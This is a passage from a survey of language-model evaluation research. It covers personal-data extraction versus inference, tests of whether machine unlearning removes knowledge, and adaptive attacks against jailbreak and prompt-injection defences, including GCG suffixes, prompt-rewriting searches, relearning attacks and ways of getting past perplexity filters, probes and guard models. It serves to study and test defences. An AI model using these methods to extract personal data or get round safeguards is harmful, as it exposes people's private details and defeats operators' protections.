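A verified address may still be a good guess. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of each detail the prompt already contained. For a detail $s$ and a prompt $p$, the overlap is

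$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{LCS}(s,p)}{|s|}$$

where $|s|$ is the number of characters in the detail and LCS is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters found in both. The measure ignores capitals and punctuation. For an email address, the researchers calculate the overlap separately for the part before the @ sign and for the domain without its ending, then average the two, weighted by length.

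Suppose the prompt gives only the name Tilda Kettle, and the address without its ending is tilda.kettle@example. All 11 letters before the @ sign are in the prompt, so that part has an overlap of 1. The domain has seven letters and shares at most two in a row with the name ("le"), for an overlap of 2/7. The weighted average is 13/18, or 0.72.

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual base models with public training data, in 32 languages. They gave each model the 100 tokens that came before an email address or phone number in the training text. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 527 email addresses (1.1%) and 118 phone numbers (0.2%). The overlap between the prompt and the correct answer averaged 0.90 for the email addresses it completed and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the overlap averaged 0.85 for those it completed and 0.18 for those it missed.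 The model hardly ever succeeded when the overlap was below 0.5. In many successful cases, the prompt already contained a nearly identical number, such as a fax number.

Prompts that gave only a person's name worked even less often. The largest model produced the right email address for 0.06% of these prompts, and most of the correct addresses were Gmail addresses that closely matched the person's name.

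Luo and colleagues then repeated the test on 16,826 records whose email addresses were not in the training data. At the same level of overlap, the model succeeded about as often on these as on the training records. Since it can't have memorised these addresses, inference could account for most of its successes on the training records too. The researchers conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated leakage.

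This is a strong argument against counting every correct completion as memorised, but high overlap doesn't prove that a model guessed. This test would exclude Kettle's address even if a model had memorised it, because so much of the address can be guessed from the name. Counting only low-overlap cases therefore gives a cautious estimate of memorisation that can miss real cases.

Luo and colleagues also asked the models for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone. The largest model wrote 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, less than 0.3% of the candidates of each type. They call this leakage negligible and note that many outputs were general contacts, such as a company's information address. But 2,074 real numbers is still a lot, and the published results don't show how many belonged to private individuals.

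The blank-header results look much worse, since 7.5% of GPT-J-6B's candidates were real and the prompt contained no names. Luo and colleagues tested the same model on Enron emails, using the text before each address as the prompt. It completed 333 addresses correctly, with an average overlap of 0.77, compared with 0.55 for those it missed. Cues in the prompt evidently helped in that test, but they can't explain addresses generated after an empty header. Many of those addresses appeared repeatedly in the same layout in the model's training data, which makes memorisation more plausible.

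The model can still infer an address by writing a name in its reply and then putting that name into the company's usual address format. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have produced some of their verified addresses this way. A tester could estimate how many by having a simple program make 4,963 guesses from common names in that format and counting the real addresses.

Phone numbers are harder to guess. A random ten-digit number would match one of the 27,262 on the list about three times in a million. A match is much more likely if a company's numbers share their first six digits, because a model that learned those digits only has to guess the last four.

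### The same prompt in another language

Translating a prompt changes nearly all its words but keeps many of its cues. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took English web passages from the Pile that preceded 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers. They gave seven models the 200 tokens before each detail, first in English and then in French, Italian, Spanish and German, and also tried English paraphrases. They counted only exact matches as successes.

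The table shows some of the counts, with the most successful translation in each case.

| Model and detail | Original English | Best translation | English paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Twitter handles | 548 | 501 (Italian) | 127 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, email addresses | 328 | 227 (Spanish) | 123 |
| GPT-J 6B, email addresses | 726 | 121 (French) | 226 |
| GPT-J 6B, phone numbers | 495 | 21 (Spanish) | 50 |

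Nazare and colleagues searched the web for 200 of the translated passages for each type of detail and found no copies, so the models had probably not seen the translations in training. They conclude that details memorised in English can leak in other languages, especially from models with multilingual training, and that testing only in English underestimates the risk.

Testing in several languages is sensible, but the study doesn't show how many of these details the models had memorized. It didn't control for overlap between the original passages and their translations, and a faithful translation keeps the names of people and websites and the order of the passage. Many Twitter handles resemble their owners' names, so a model that reads Italian well could infer some handles from the names. The developers of Llama and Qwen haven't confirmed that these passages were in the models' training data.

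The paraphrasing instructions required proper names to stay the same, yet the number of leaked email addresses and handles fell to roughly a quarter or a third, so the names alone were not enough to produce most of the leaks. However, the paraphrases could also reorder the passage, which may have removed the sign that a contact detail came next. A comparison with pages written after the models' training would show how much inference contributed.

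### Before and after fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records can use the model from before fine-tuning as a control. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used this comparison to study names that appeared only in the training inputs. One task was to classify financial documents, so the model never had to write the names in them. After fine-tuning, the researchers gave the model the 50 tokens before each name and let it continue.

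On synthetic financial documents, a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B produced the correct name 3,601 times, compared with 3,402 times for the original model. The number of different names fell slightly, from 1,758 to 1,720. Most of the successes therefore didn't depend on fine-tuning, although the count of 3,601 alone would suggest a serious leak.

The researchers also used 26,306 private discharge summaries from a German hospital. The model produced the correct name once before fine-tuning and once after. When the prompt also included the first letter of the name, the model produced the correct name 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after, though both totals involved only 15 different names. The 91 came from a model that leaked more than usual, since the average over several training runs was about 46.

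A looser scoring rule counted any name found anywhere in the hospital dataset, even if it belonged to a different patient or doctor. Under this rule, the original model "recovered" 719 different names from records it had almost certainly never seen. A model can produce such matches by generating common German names, so a tester has to check that each name belongs to the specific record being tested.

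Fine-tuning made the model assign higher probabilities to the real names in the hospital records, even when another continuation remained more likely, so these counts don't fully reflect its effect. The effect on the counts varied with model size. Llama 3.2 3B produced six correct names both before and after fine-tuning, while Llama 3.1 8B went from 13 to eight.

Repetition also mattered less than in the Enron tests. A name's frequency in the discharge summaries explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers trained it with much larger updates.

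### When a model counts as anonymous

In the European Union, the result of an extraction test can affect which legal duties apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but, as Velli (2024) explains, not anonymous information. A developer whose model counts as anonymous can therefore argue that the GDPR doesn't cover the model itself, even if the training data was personal.

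The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the authorities that enforce the regulation. In Opinion 28/2024, EDPB (2024) rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and advised authorities to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely, or "insignificant" in the opinion's wording:

- someone directly extracts personal data about the people whose data went into the model, including by probabilistic methods;
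- someone obtains such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

The assessment must consider all the means that the controller or others are reasonably likely to use. The controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must supply the evidence. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, includes resistance to model inversion and other attacks in that evidence. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* recommends a documented procedure that records the likelihood of each route.

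A test with ordinary questions is weak evidence under this standard, because it would have missed the word-repetition attack, which needed only a paid account. A controller has good reason to try published attacks, repeated sampling and several languages. If the weights are public, it should also consider fine-tuning and gradient-based search.

The legal question also covers more than memorisation. A public address can still be personal data. The case is less clear if a model correctly infers the address of someone in its training data, because the opinion refers to obtaining that person's data and the model may not have stored the address. An invented address is not evidence of extraction, but it may still cause harm if the model attaches it to a real person.

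A controller should therefore report verified, inferred and invented details separately, along with the results of the control test. The opinion dates from 17 December 2024, so anyone relying on it should also check later court rulings and guidance.

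## Testing whether machine unlearning removed knowledge

Developers use machine unlearning to honour requests to delete personal data, or to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before releasing it. They divide the training data into a forget set, which should stop influencing the model, and a retain set, which should keep its influence.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes the gold standard as comparing the unlearned model with one retrained on the retain set alone, which follows the strict definition of unlearning. The survey notes that retraining a modern language model costs too much. Most studies therefore use indirect measures, such as whether the model still answers questions about the forget set.

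### Common unlearning methods

Gradient difference, one of the simplest methods, continues training with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of forgetting. Lowering this loss makes the forget set less probable while preserving predictions on the retain set. The forget loss can rise without limit, though, and this can ruin the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) avoids the problem by treating the forgotten answer as a rejected response and limiting the penalty. SimNPO is a simpler version of it.

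Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) adds noise to the model's internal activations when the input concerns a forbidden topic, so the model tends to write gibberish. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know". Prompt-based methods add examples or learned instructions to the input without changing the model's weights, so they can only suppress knowledge.

### TOFU and WMDP

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, uses 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. A researcher teaches a model all 4,000 answers, then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the researcher knows that the model learned about them during fine-tuning. Retraining a model without the forgotten authors also takes little compute, because the researcher only has to repeat that short fine-tuning.

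WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests real knowledge related to dangerous uses of biology, chemistry and computer security. Its biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. Researchers usually have no retrained model for comparison, because the knowledge comes from pretraining.

A low score on multiple-choice questions also doesn't establish that a model has lost the knowledge. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 unlearning methods and also graded the models' written answers. Some methods left almost none of the target information in these answers, RMU left an intermediate amount, and one method left considerably more.

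### Recovering answers from unlearned models

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model from 2023. Two had gone through unlearning, one with RMU and the other with NPO, and the third had ordinary refusal training on the same topics. They took the answer option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so they could detect remaining knowledge even when the model would have refused to reply.

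Earlier tests had found GCG ineffective against RMU. Łucki and colleagues suspected that RMU's noise was disrupting the search, so they changed the loss and placed the optimised tokens before the question, where the tokens could stop the model from recognising the topic. They optimised each prefix on only six questions. They also tried removing the directions that unlearning had introduced into the model's activations, and fine-tuning the model on ten examples from the retain set. Before unlearning, the model answered 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly.

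| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Optimised prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Directions removed from activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The prefix recovered about 70% of the accuracy that RMU had removed. RMU was no harder to reverse than refusal training, and NPO was only somewhat harder. Łucki and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, as safety training does. However, the prefixes did not fully restore the RMU model, which could hold a conversation again but often gave wrong written answers.

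*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model to rewrite the questions. The program starts with the original question, scores the target model's replies, keeps the best prompts and has the second model rewrite them. It can try up to 4,220 prompts per question over five rounds and stops at the first success. A judge model scores replies to TOFU questions. For WMDP, an attack succeeds if the correct option becomes the most probable one.

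The table gives success rates for some of the unlearning methods on 400 TOFU questions and 100 WMDP biology questions. The comparison attack samples up to 1,000 replies without adapting the prompt.

| Unlearning method | TOFU, original question | TOFU, 1,000 samples | TOFU, REBEL | WMDP, original question | WMDP, 1,000 samples | WMDP, REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% | 25% | 44% | 60% |
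| SimNPO | 2% | 45.25% | 60% | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 1.75% | 8.25% | 21% | 24% | 31% |
| "I don't know" training | 0.5% | 3.25% | 22% | 32% | 66% | 93% |

REBEL had about four times as many attempts as the comparison attack, so its lead doesn't come only from adapting the prompts. Still, the original questions clearly missed a lot of the knowledge that remained. SimNPO appeared to have removed 98% of the TOFU answers, but just sampling more replies recovered nearly half.

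In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) compared two prompt-based methods with four that change the weights, all starting from the same 3-billion-parameter model. They used Forget Quality, a score that is high when a model behaves like the retrained model on the forget set. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, the prompt-based methods scored 0.006 or less, RMU scored 0.58, and NPO, SimNPO and AltPO (which also rewards plausible alternative answers) scored at least 0.94.

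They then attacked the four weight-changing methods with eight kinds of prompt, including role-play and false claims of authority. Average success rates ranged from 72.8% for NPO to 84.3% for RMU, close to the model's 87.5% before unlearning. SimNPO had a Forget Quality of 0.999 on the same authors, but its attack success rate was 74.7%.

These high rates call for caution because the attacks covered only 40 questions about two authors, and the judge counted a leak whenever its score passed 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When one of the researchers checked ten replies by hand, the judge was right about seven. It had counted two wrong answers as leaks, including one that described a florist and a game developer as an architect and a journalist. Some correct answers were also easy to guess, such as the paper's main example of a recovered fact, that an author with the surname Al-Kuwaiti was born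 in Kuwait City.

Questions in seven other languages, without adversarial wording, produced a measured leak rate of only 2.95%. This rate was measured differently, by counting words shared with the reference answer. The measured rate was zero in Arabic and Japanese, but this method would miss a correct reply in either language unless someone translated it first.

### When the search supplies the answer

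A successful attack doesn't prove that the model still had the knowledge. The search may have found a prompt that contains the answer, or one that makes the model output text it never learned, such as the random tokens in *Claudini*.

REBEL is open to this objection because its rewriting model sees the correct answer. The model is instructed not to put the answer in the prompt, but it sometimes does so anyway. In one published example, the original question is where an invented author grew up, and the rewritten prompt mentions "Hina Ameen's upbringing in Karachi", which contains the answer. The target model had already named Karachi in reply to the original question, but the judge missed it.

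On WMDP, the rewriting model also receives the probability of every option and is instructed to argue against the most probable wrong one. Even without this help, ten independent random guesses among four options would include the correct one 94% of the time. REBEL can make thousands of attempts, so its 93% could partly reflect choices that change easily with the wording. The low rates for SimNPO and gradient difference show that rewording a question doesn't always have the same effect as guessing again. But those models may have a firmer preference for one option, which is little evidence of how much they know.

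Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, raise a similar objection to the optimised prefixes of Łucki and colleagues. A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

The answer to a four-option question takes two bits, so 55% of about 1,300 answers would take 1,430 bits. In principle, the prefix could therefore hold all the answers the model got right.

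This calculation shows how much information a prefix could hold, but not that the search stored the answers in it. Łucki and colleagues optimised the prefix on six questions, whose correct options amount to 12 bits, and the search had no direct access to the other answers. More plausibly, the prefix changed how the model handles such questions in general.

An optimised prefix can raise a model's accuracy without reversing any unlearning, which could mislead a tester. Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then used seven questions to optimise a prefix on this copy. The same prefix raised the accuracy of the ordinary model, which had gone through no unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix injected knowledge, although it may instead have helped the model use knowledge it already had. Łucki and colleagues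 give no result for their prefix on the original Zephyr, so their gains may include a similar effect.

The answer format also matters. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the optimised prefix nearly restored the original accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the option letters, but helped little when the model had to write its answer.

### The same search on a retrained model

The most direct control is to run the same search on a model that was not trained on the forget set. The tester should repeat the whole search, not just reuse the finished prompts, because prompts optimised on one model often fail on another. The budget, judge and helper models must also stay the same.

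Let $O$, $U$ and $R$ be the success rates on the original, unlearned and retrained models. The share of the original model's advantage that survives unlearning is

$$\frac{U - R}{O - R}$$

Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of questions with the original model and 60% with the unlearned one. If it succeeds on 10% with the retrained model, about 63% of the original model's advantage over the retrained model remains after unlearning. If it succeeds on 45%, only a third remains, and the other successes can be explained without surviving knowledge.

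Neither Rybak and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues report attacking a retrained model, although TOFU makes this control practical. Their results show that ordinary questions are a poor test of unlearning, but they don't show how much knowledge remained. For WMDP, a tester could add invented facts to the training data and apply the unlearning method to those as well. This would show how well the method and the attack work on knowledge of known origin.

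### The adversarial compression ratio

The adversarial compression ratio is a control for exact text and doesn't need a retrained model. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, define it for a model $M$ and a target text $y$ as

$$\text{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

where $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model output $y$ exactly, and the bars count tokens. If a 10-token prompt forces 40 tokens of text, the ratio is 4. If the shortest prompt has 60 tokens, the ratio is 0.67. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a training text as memorised if its ratio is above 1, since a prompt shorter than the text presumably leaves the model to supply the rest.

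The program starts with five random tokens and runs GCG. If it finds a prompt that works, it tries again with one token fewer. If it doesn't, it adds five tokens and tries again. The program can miss shorter prompts, so the measured ratio may be too low.

On the Pythia models, this method never compressed random strings or sentences from news articles published after training. By this measure, Pythia 1.4B had memorised nearly half of a set of famous quotations and a smaller share of Wikipedia sentences.

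The ratio also revealed incomplete unlearning. After 16 steps of gradient ascent on TOFU, a small model could not exactly complete any of the answers it was trained to forget, but short prompts still produced a considerable share of them. After researchers tried to make Llama 2 forget Harry Potter, the ratio showed almost as much memorised text as before.

A ratio above 1 does not prove memorisation, because a prompt token can carry more information than a token of ordinary prose. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry 15 bits, so ten can carry 150. If a model needs about three bits per token to predict ordinary English, an unseen 40-token sentence takes only 120 bits. In principle, a 10-token prompt could specify that sentence, giving a ratio of 4. Such prompts are hard to find, but Cooper and colleagues' test with a remark from 2026 shows that text a model never saw can have a ratio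 above 1. Testers should therefore compare a text's ratio with its ratio on a retrained model, or with the ratio for similar text that the model never saw.

### Natively Unlearnable models

In June 2026, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan applied both controls to a model designed for unlearning from the start. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* divides the neurons in part of each layer into a shared backbone and a pool of "sinks". The backbone is active for every document, while each source of data activates only a small, fixed set of sinks. A random number generator picks these sinks based on the source's name.

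In the main experiment, a model with one billion parameters learned from about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks. Any one article activated 100 of the sinks in each layer, so two articles shared an average of 1.25 sinks per layer.

Facts found in only one article tend to be stored in that article's sinks. The backbone also receives updates from every other article, and these interfere with learning such a fact. The article's own sinks face much less interference, so they learn it sooner. Facts that many articles repeat accumulate in the backbone. To unlearn an article, the developer stops activating its sinks, without further training.

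Ghosal and colleagues tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions and counted a fact as present if the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than it gave the wrong answers on average. Without the article's sinks, the model lost facts that were also missing from the retrained model, but kept facts that appeared in several articles.

The unlearned model also kept some facts that appeared only in the forgotten article. The retrained model got these right too, presumably by inferring them from other articles. Without the retrained model for comparison, a tester would have counted them as failures of unlearning.

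For the adversarial tests, the researchers trained another model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, and a comparison model on the web text alone. With the first model's Harry Potter sinks off, GCG achieved about the same compression ratios on text from the books for both models. The two models also learned at similar rates when the researchers fine-tuned them on part of the books and tested them on the rest. The same fine-tuning reversed NPO unlearning in an ordinary model within ten steps.

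This is stronger evidence of removal than a low attack success rate, because the same attacks gained about as little from a model that never saw the books. However, the models were small, and the developer has to define the sources before training, so handling requests that don't match one of them remains an open problem. In these tests, the researchers switched off the sinks by activating those of the most similar other source. Anyone with the model's weights could switch the original sinks back on, unless the developer had also set those sinks' weights to zero.

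### Prompting or brief retraining

Brief retraining, often called a relearning attack, usually recovers more than prompting. In Łucki and colleagues' tests on RMU, retraining on ten retain-set examples raised accuracy to 61.6%, while the optimised prefix raised it to 53.9%. The unlearning method in *BLADE* (2026) resisted paraphrases, jailbreaks and GCG suffixes on TOFU, but performed worse after fine-tuning on the forget set.

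Retraining a model on the forget set teaches it the answers again, so some recovery is inevitable. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a better test, in which a model is retrained on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and questioned only about the rest. Knowledge of the rest came back substantially, and in most of the models it also came back after retraining on harmless data.

Even this design can give misleading results. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. The model's accuracy on questions about the other invented authors rose significantly, although it had never seen anything about them, so it must have picked up patterns in how the questions and answers were written. The source of the training examples also needs careful reporting. Feng and colleagues cite 62.4% accuracy for RMU after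 training on five examples from the retain set, but in Łucki and colleagues' results those five examples come from the forget set.

Prompting and retraining can also rank unlearning methods differently. On WMDP, NPO and SimNPO had similar scores on the original questions and similar relearning curves, but REBEL succeeded on 60% of questions against NPO and 33% against SimNPO. On TOFU, SimNPO was more vulnerable than NPO.

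For a closed model behind a paid interface, prompting is the more relevant test unless the company also sells fine-tuning. If the weights are public, the developer should assume that someone will train the model further. In either case, the right comparison is a model retrained without the removed data. If the unlearned model learns held-out facts much faster than a model never trained on them, it probably still encodes some of that knowledge.

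### Recovering the forgotten questions

Unlearning can also reveal what someone wanted to hide. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse questions about whether a particular person went bankrupt. If the model answers the same question about everyone else, its refusal suggests there was information to remove.

In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such refusals. Their attack needs only the model's text replies and questions from the retain set. It extracts names from those questions and turns the questions into templates, such as "Where was this person born?". It first tries a broad sample of names and templates, then focuses on combinations that seem likely to produce refusals, and retests the leading names. Finally, it puts the most suspicious name into every template and keeps the questions that the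 model refuses to answer.

The researchers tested three models, three unlearning methods and three datasets, usually with one forgotten person or pair of names. The attack identified the right name or pair every time. On average, it recovered 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the dataset. Only 58% to 68% of the questions it reported were correct, so an attacker would also wrongly identify many questions as forgotten. On TOFU, it used 5,000 queries, or 0.6% of the possible combinations.

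On one dataset, NPO left no measurable overlap between the model's replies and the forgotten answers, but the attack still recovered 96% of the questions. The attack depends on the forgotten person also appearing in the retained questions, and on the model refusing in a recognisable way.

This result shows that the model differs from a retrained one, which would have no special tendency to refuse those questions, but it doesn't show that the answers survived in the weights. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods for a related weakness, that an outsider can tell from a model's replies which data it was made to forget. Only four methods fully passed on TOFU with 10% of the authors forgotten.

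Their remedy brings the replies close to those of a retrained model on this measure, but it still uses the original model to draft each reply. A filter then rejects drafts to which the original model assigns a much higher probability than the unlearned model does. A user who sees only the final replies may be unable to tell this system from a retrained model, even though the original weights still contain everything the company promised to remove.

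## Testing defences against an attacker who adapts

Developers defend a model by filtering or rewriting prompts, changing its training, or checking replies before users see them. Testing a new defence with old adversarial prompts only shows whether it stops those prompts. An attacker who fails will usually try something else, and may know how the defence works. A sound test therefore uses an adaptive attack, which the tester designs or tunes against that defence.

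### Filters, rewording and adversarial training

In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested several simple defences against GCG. The models they used are now old, but developers still rely on the same ideas.

A perplexity filter rejects improbable text. It uses a language model to compute the average penalty per token,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. Suppose a 20-token request for a rude limerick averages 3 and a 20-token GCG suffix averages 10. Together they average 6.5, so a threshold of 5 would catch them. After 200 tokens of ordinary text, the same suffix would only raise the average to about 3.6. Some filters therefore check short windows of text separately.

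Jain and colleagues set the threshold for their perplexity filters so that every plain AdvBench request passed. The filters caught at least 99% of GCG prompts on each of five models but also flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions. The researchers then added low perplexity to GCG's objective. Only about 20% of the new suffixes passed the windowed filter, and giving perplexity more weight made the attack ineffective. GCG is evidently bad at producing fluent text, but other attacks may be better at it.

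Another defence has a second model paraphrase the prompt, which should keep the request but remove the suffix. This reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no suffix. It also made answers to ordinary instructions about 10% to 15% worse. An attacker who knows the paraphrasing model may still get a suffix through it. Jain and colleagues used GCG to make one such model return a ten-token adversarial string unchanged.

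Randomising the input is a milder change. Retokenisation does this by splitting some words into smaller pieces than usual, such as "teapot" into "tea" and "pot", to break up the token combinations a suffix relies on. It lowered GCG's success rate on Vicuna to 52%, but raised the success rate of harmful requests without a suffix from 6% to 11%.

In adversarial training, developers add attacks to the training data with refusals as the correct replies. They can generate new attacks at every training step for image models, but a GCG suffix for a language model can take hours to find, so Jain and colleagues used attack prompts that people had written. GCG still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 96% without this training. When Jain and colleagues also trained the model away from harmful replies, it responded to almost everything by repeating the same token.

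### Safeguards alone and in combination

Some newer defences work on a model's internal activations. Circuit Breakers, for example, trains the model to divert the activations that lead to harmful output. Other methods leave the model unchanged and add a probe, a small classifier that takes its activations as input. A guard model is a separate language model that classifies prompts, replies or both, which requires extra computation.

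*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) compared seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and their harmless counterparts. One attack added the same unreadable suffix to every request. The other used a genetic search to combine fluent sentences, adapting them to each safeguard. The table gives results for five of the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Success, fixed suffix | Success, adapted fluent prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
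|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 74% | 8% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 0% | 72% | 8% |
| Vote over four randomly altered copies | 5% | 65% | 20% |
| Middle-layer probe | 29% | 73% | 26% |
| System message encouraging refusal | 13% | 75% | 39% |
| Guard model | 0% | 3% | 26% |

The perplexity filter stopped every prompt with the suffix but none of the fluent ones. The probe caught 89% of plain harmful requests but missed every fluent prompt, because the search had moved the probe's score into the range for harmless text. Only the guard model greatly reduced the adapted attack's success. But a different attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, got past the guard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

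Developers often combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two safeguards let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same prompts, the share that passes both is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures and each $\sigma_i$ is the square root of $p_i(1-p_i)$. If each lets through 20%, both fail on 4% of prompts when their failures are independent, but on 12% when the correlation is 0.5.

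All seven safeguards together cut the attack's success rate to 2%, hardly better than the guard alone. They also refused 83% of the matched harmless prompts, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Without the guard, the other six let the attack succeed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. These results come from a weakly aligned 2023 model, so the exact rates won't carry over to current systems.

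### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) presents attacks on 12 defences, two against jailbreaks and ten against planted instructions (prompt injection). The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations.

| Type | Defences | How they work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Mark which text to trust, repeat the user's request, or add an optimised safety prompt | Above 95% in the main results |
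| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on known kinds of attack | 96% to 100% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | 71% to 94% with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden test to see whether planted text has changed the model's behaviour | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

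They used four kinds of attacker and chose the most promising for each defence:

- GCG, which they used only against RPO;
- a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five attempts per case;
- a search in which a language model rewrote the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries;
- more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

In the best-known result, Nasr and colleagues tested two defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools for office and travel tasks. The benchmark's fixed attack had success rates as low as 1%, while their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

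The success rates depended on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting and 21% against Prompt Sandwiching, while the search reached 99% and 95%. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked against either defence, while the search reached 47% and 69%. The fixed attack also never worked on GPT-5 Mini without a defence, where the search succeeded 75% of the time, so its failure against the two defences is not evidence that either one works.

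Some defences did make attacks harder. In successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. But PIGuard also reduced the model's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard barely affected ordinary tasks, but the search succeeded against it 94% of the time.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Most individual attempts failed. In one challenge, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. A defence can therefore stop most attempts and still fail against a large group of persistent people.

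### One attempt or ten

A fixed benchmark usually allows one attempt per request. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, compared this with a PAIR-style attacker that could make up to ten attempts.

The researchers tested two defences that add instructions to the prompt. The self-reminder restates the model's safety obligations, and Spotlighting tells the model to treat the user's text as data. Their layered defence uses both, then has the model reread its reply in a new context and withhold the reply if it seems harmful. They measured attack success on 300 HarmBench requests and false refusals on 250 harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones.

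| Model and defence | Fixed prompts | Ten attempts | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
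| Llama-3.1-8B, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

On Llama, the fixed prompts made the self-reminder and Spotlighting look equally strong, but Spotlighting failed about twice as often against ten attempts.

Most of the increase on Qwen came from repeated attempts, and reading the replies added little. In a sample of 100 requests, the attacker beat the layered defence on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it couldn't. The fixed prompts had succeeded on 11.

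Attacks on the undefended models also succeeded more often with ten attempts, so the higher success rates alone don't show how much the fixed prompts overstated protection. On Qwen, the layered defence reduced attack success by 71% with fixed prompts and by 39% with ten attempts. On Llama, the reductions were 82% and 75%. The fixed prompts therefore overstated the defence's protection badly on Qwen but only slightly on Llama.

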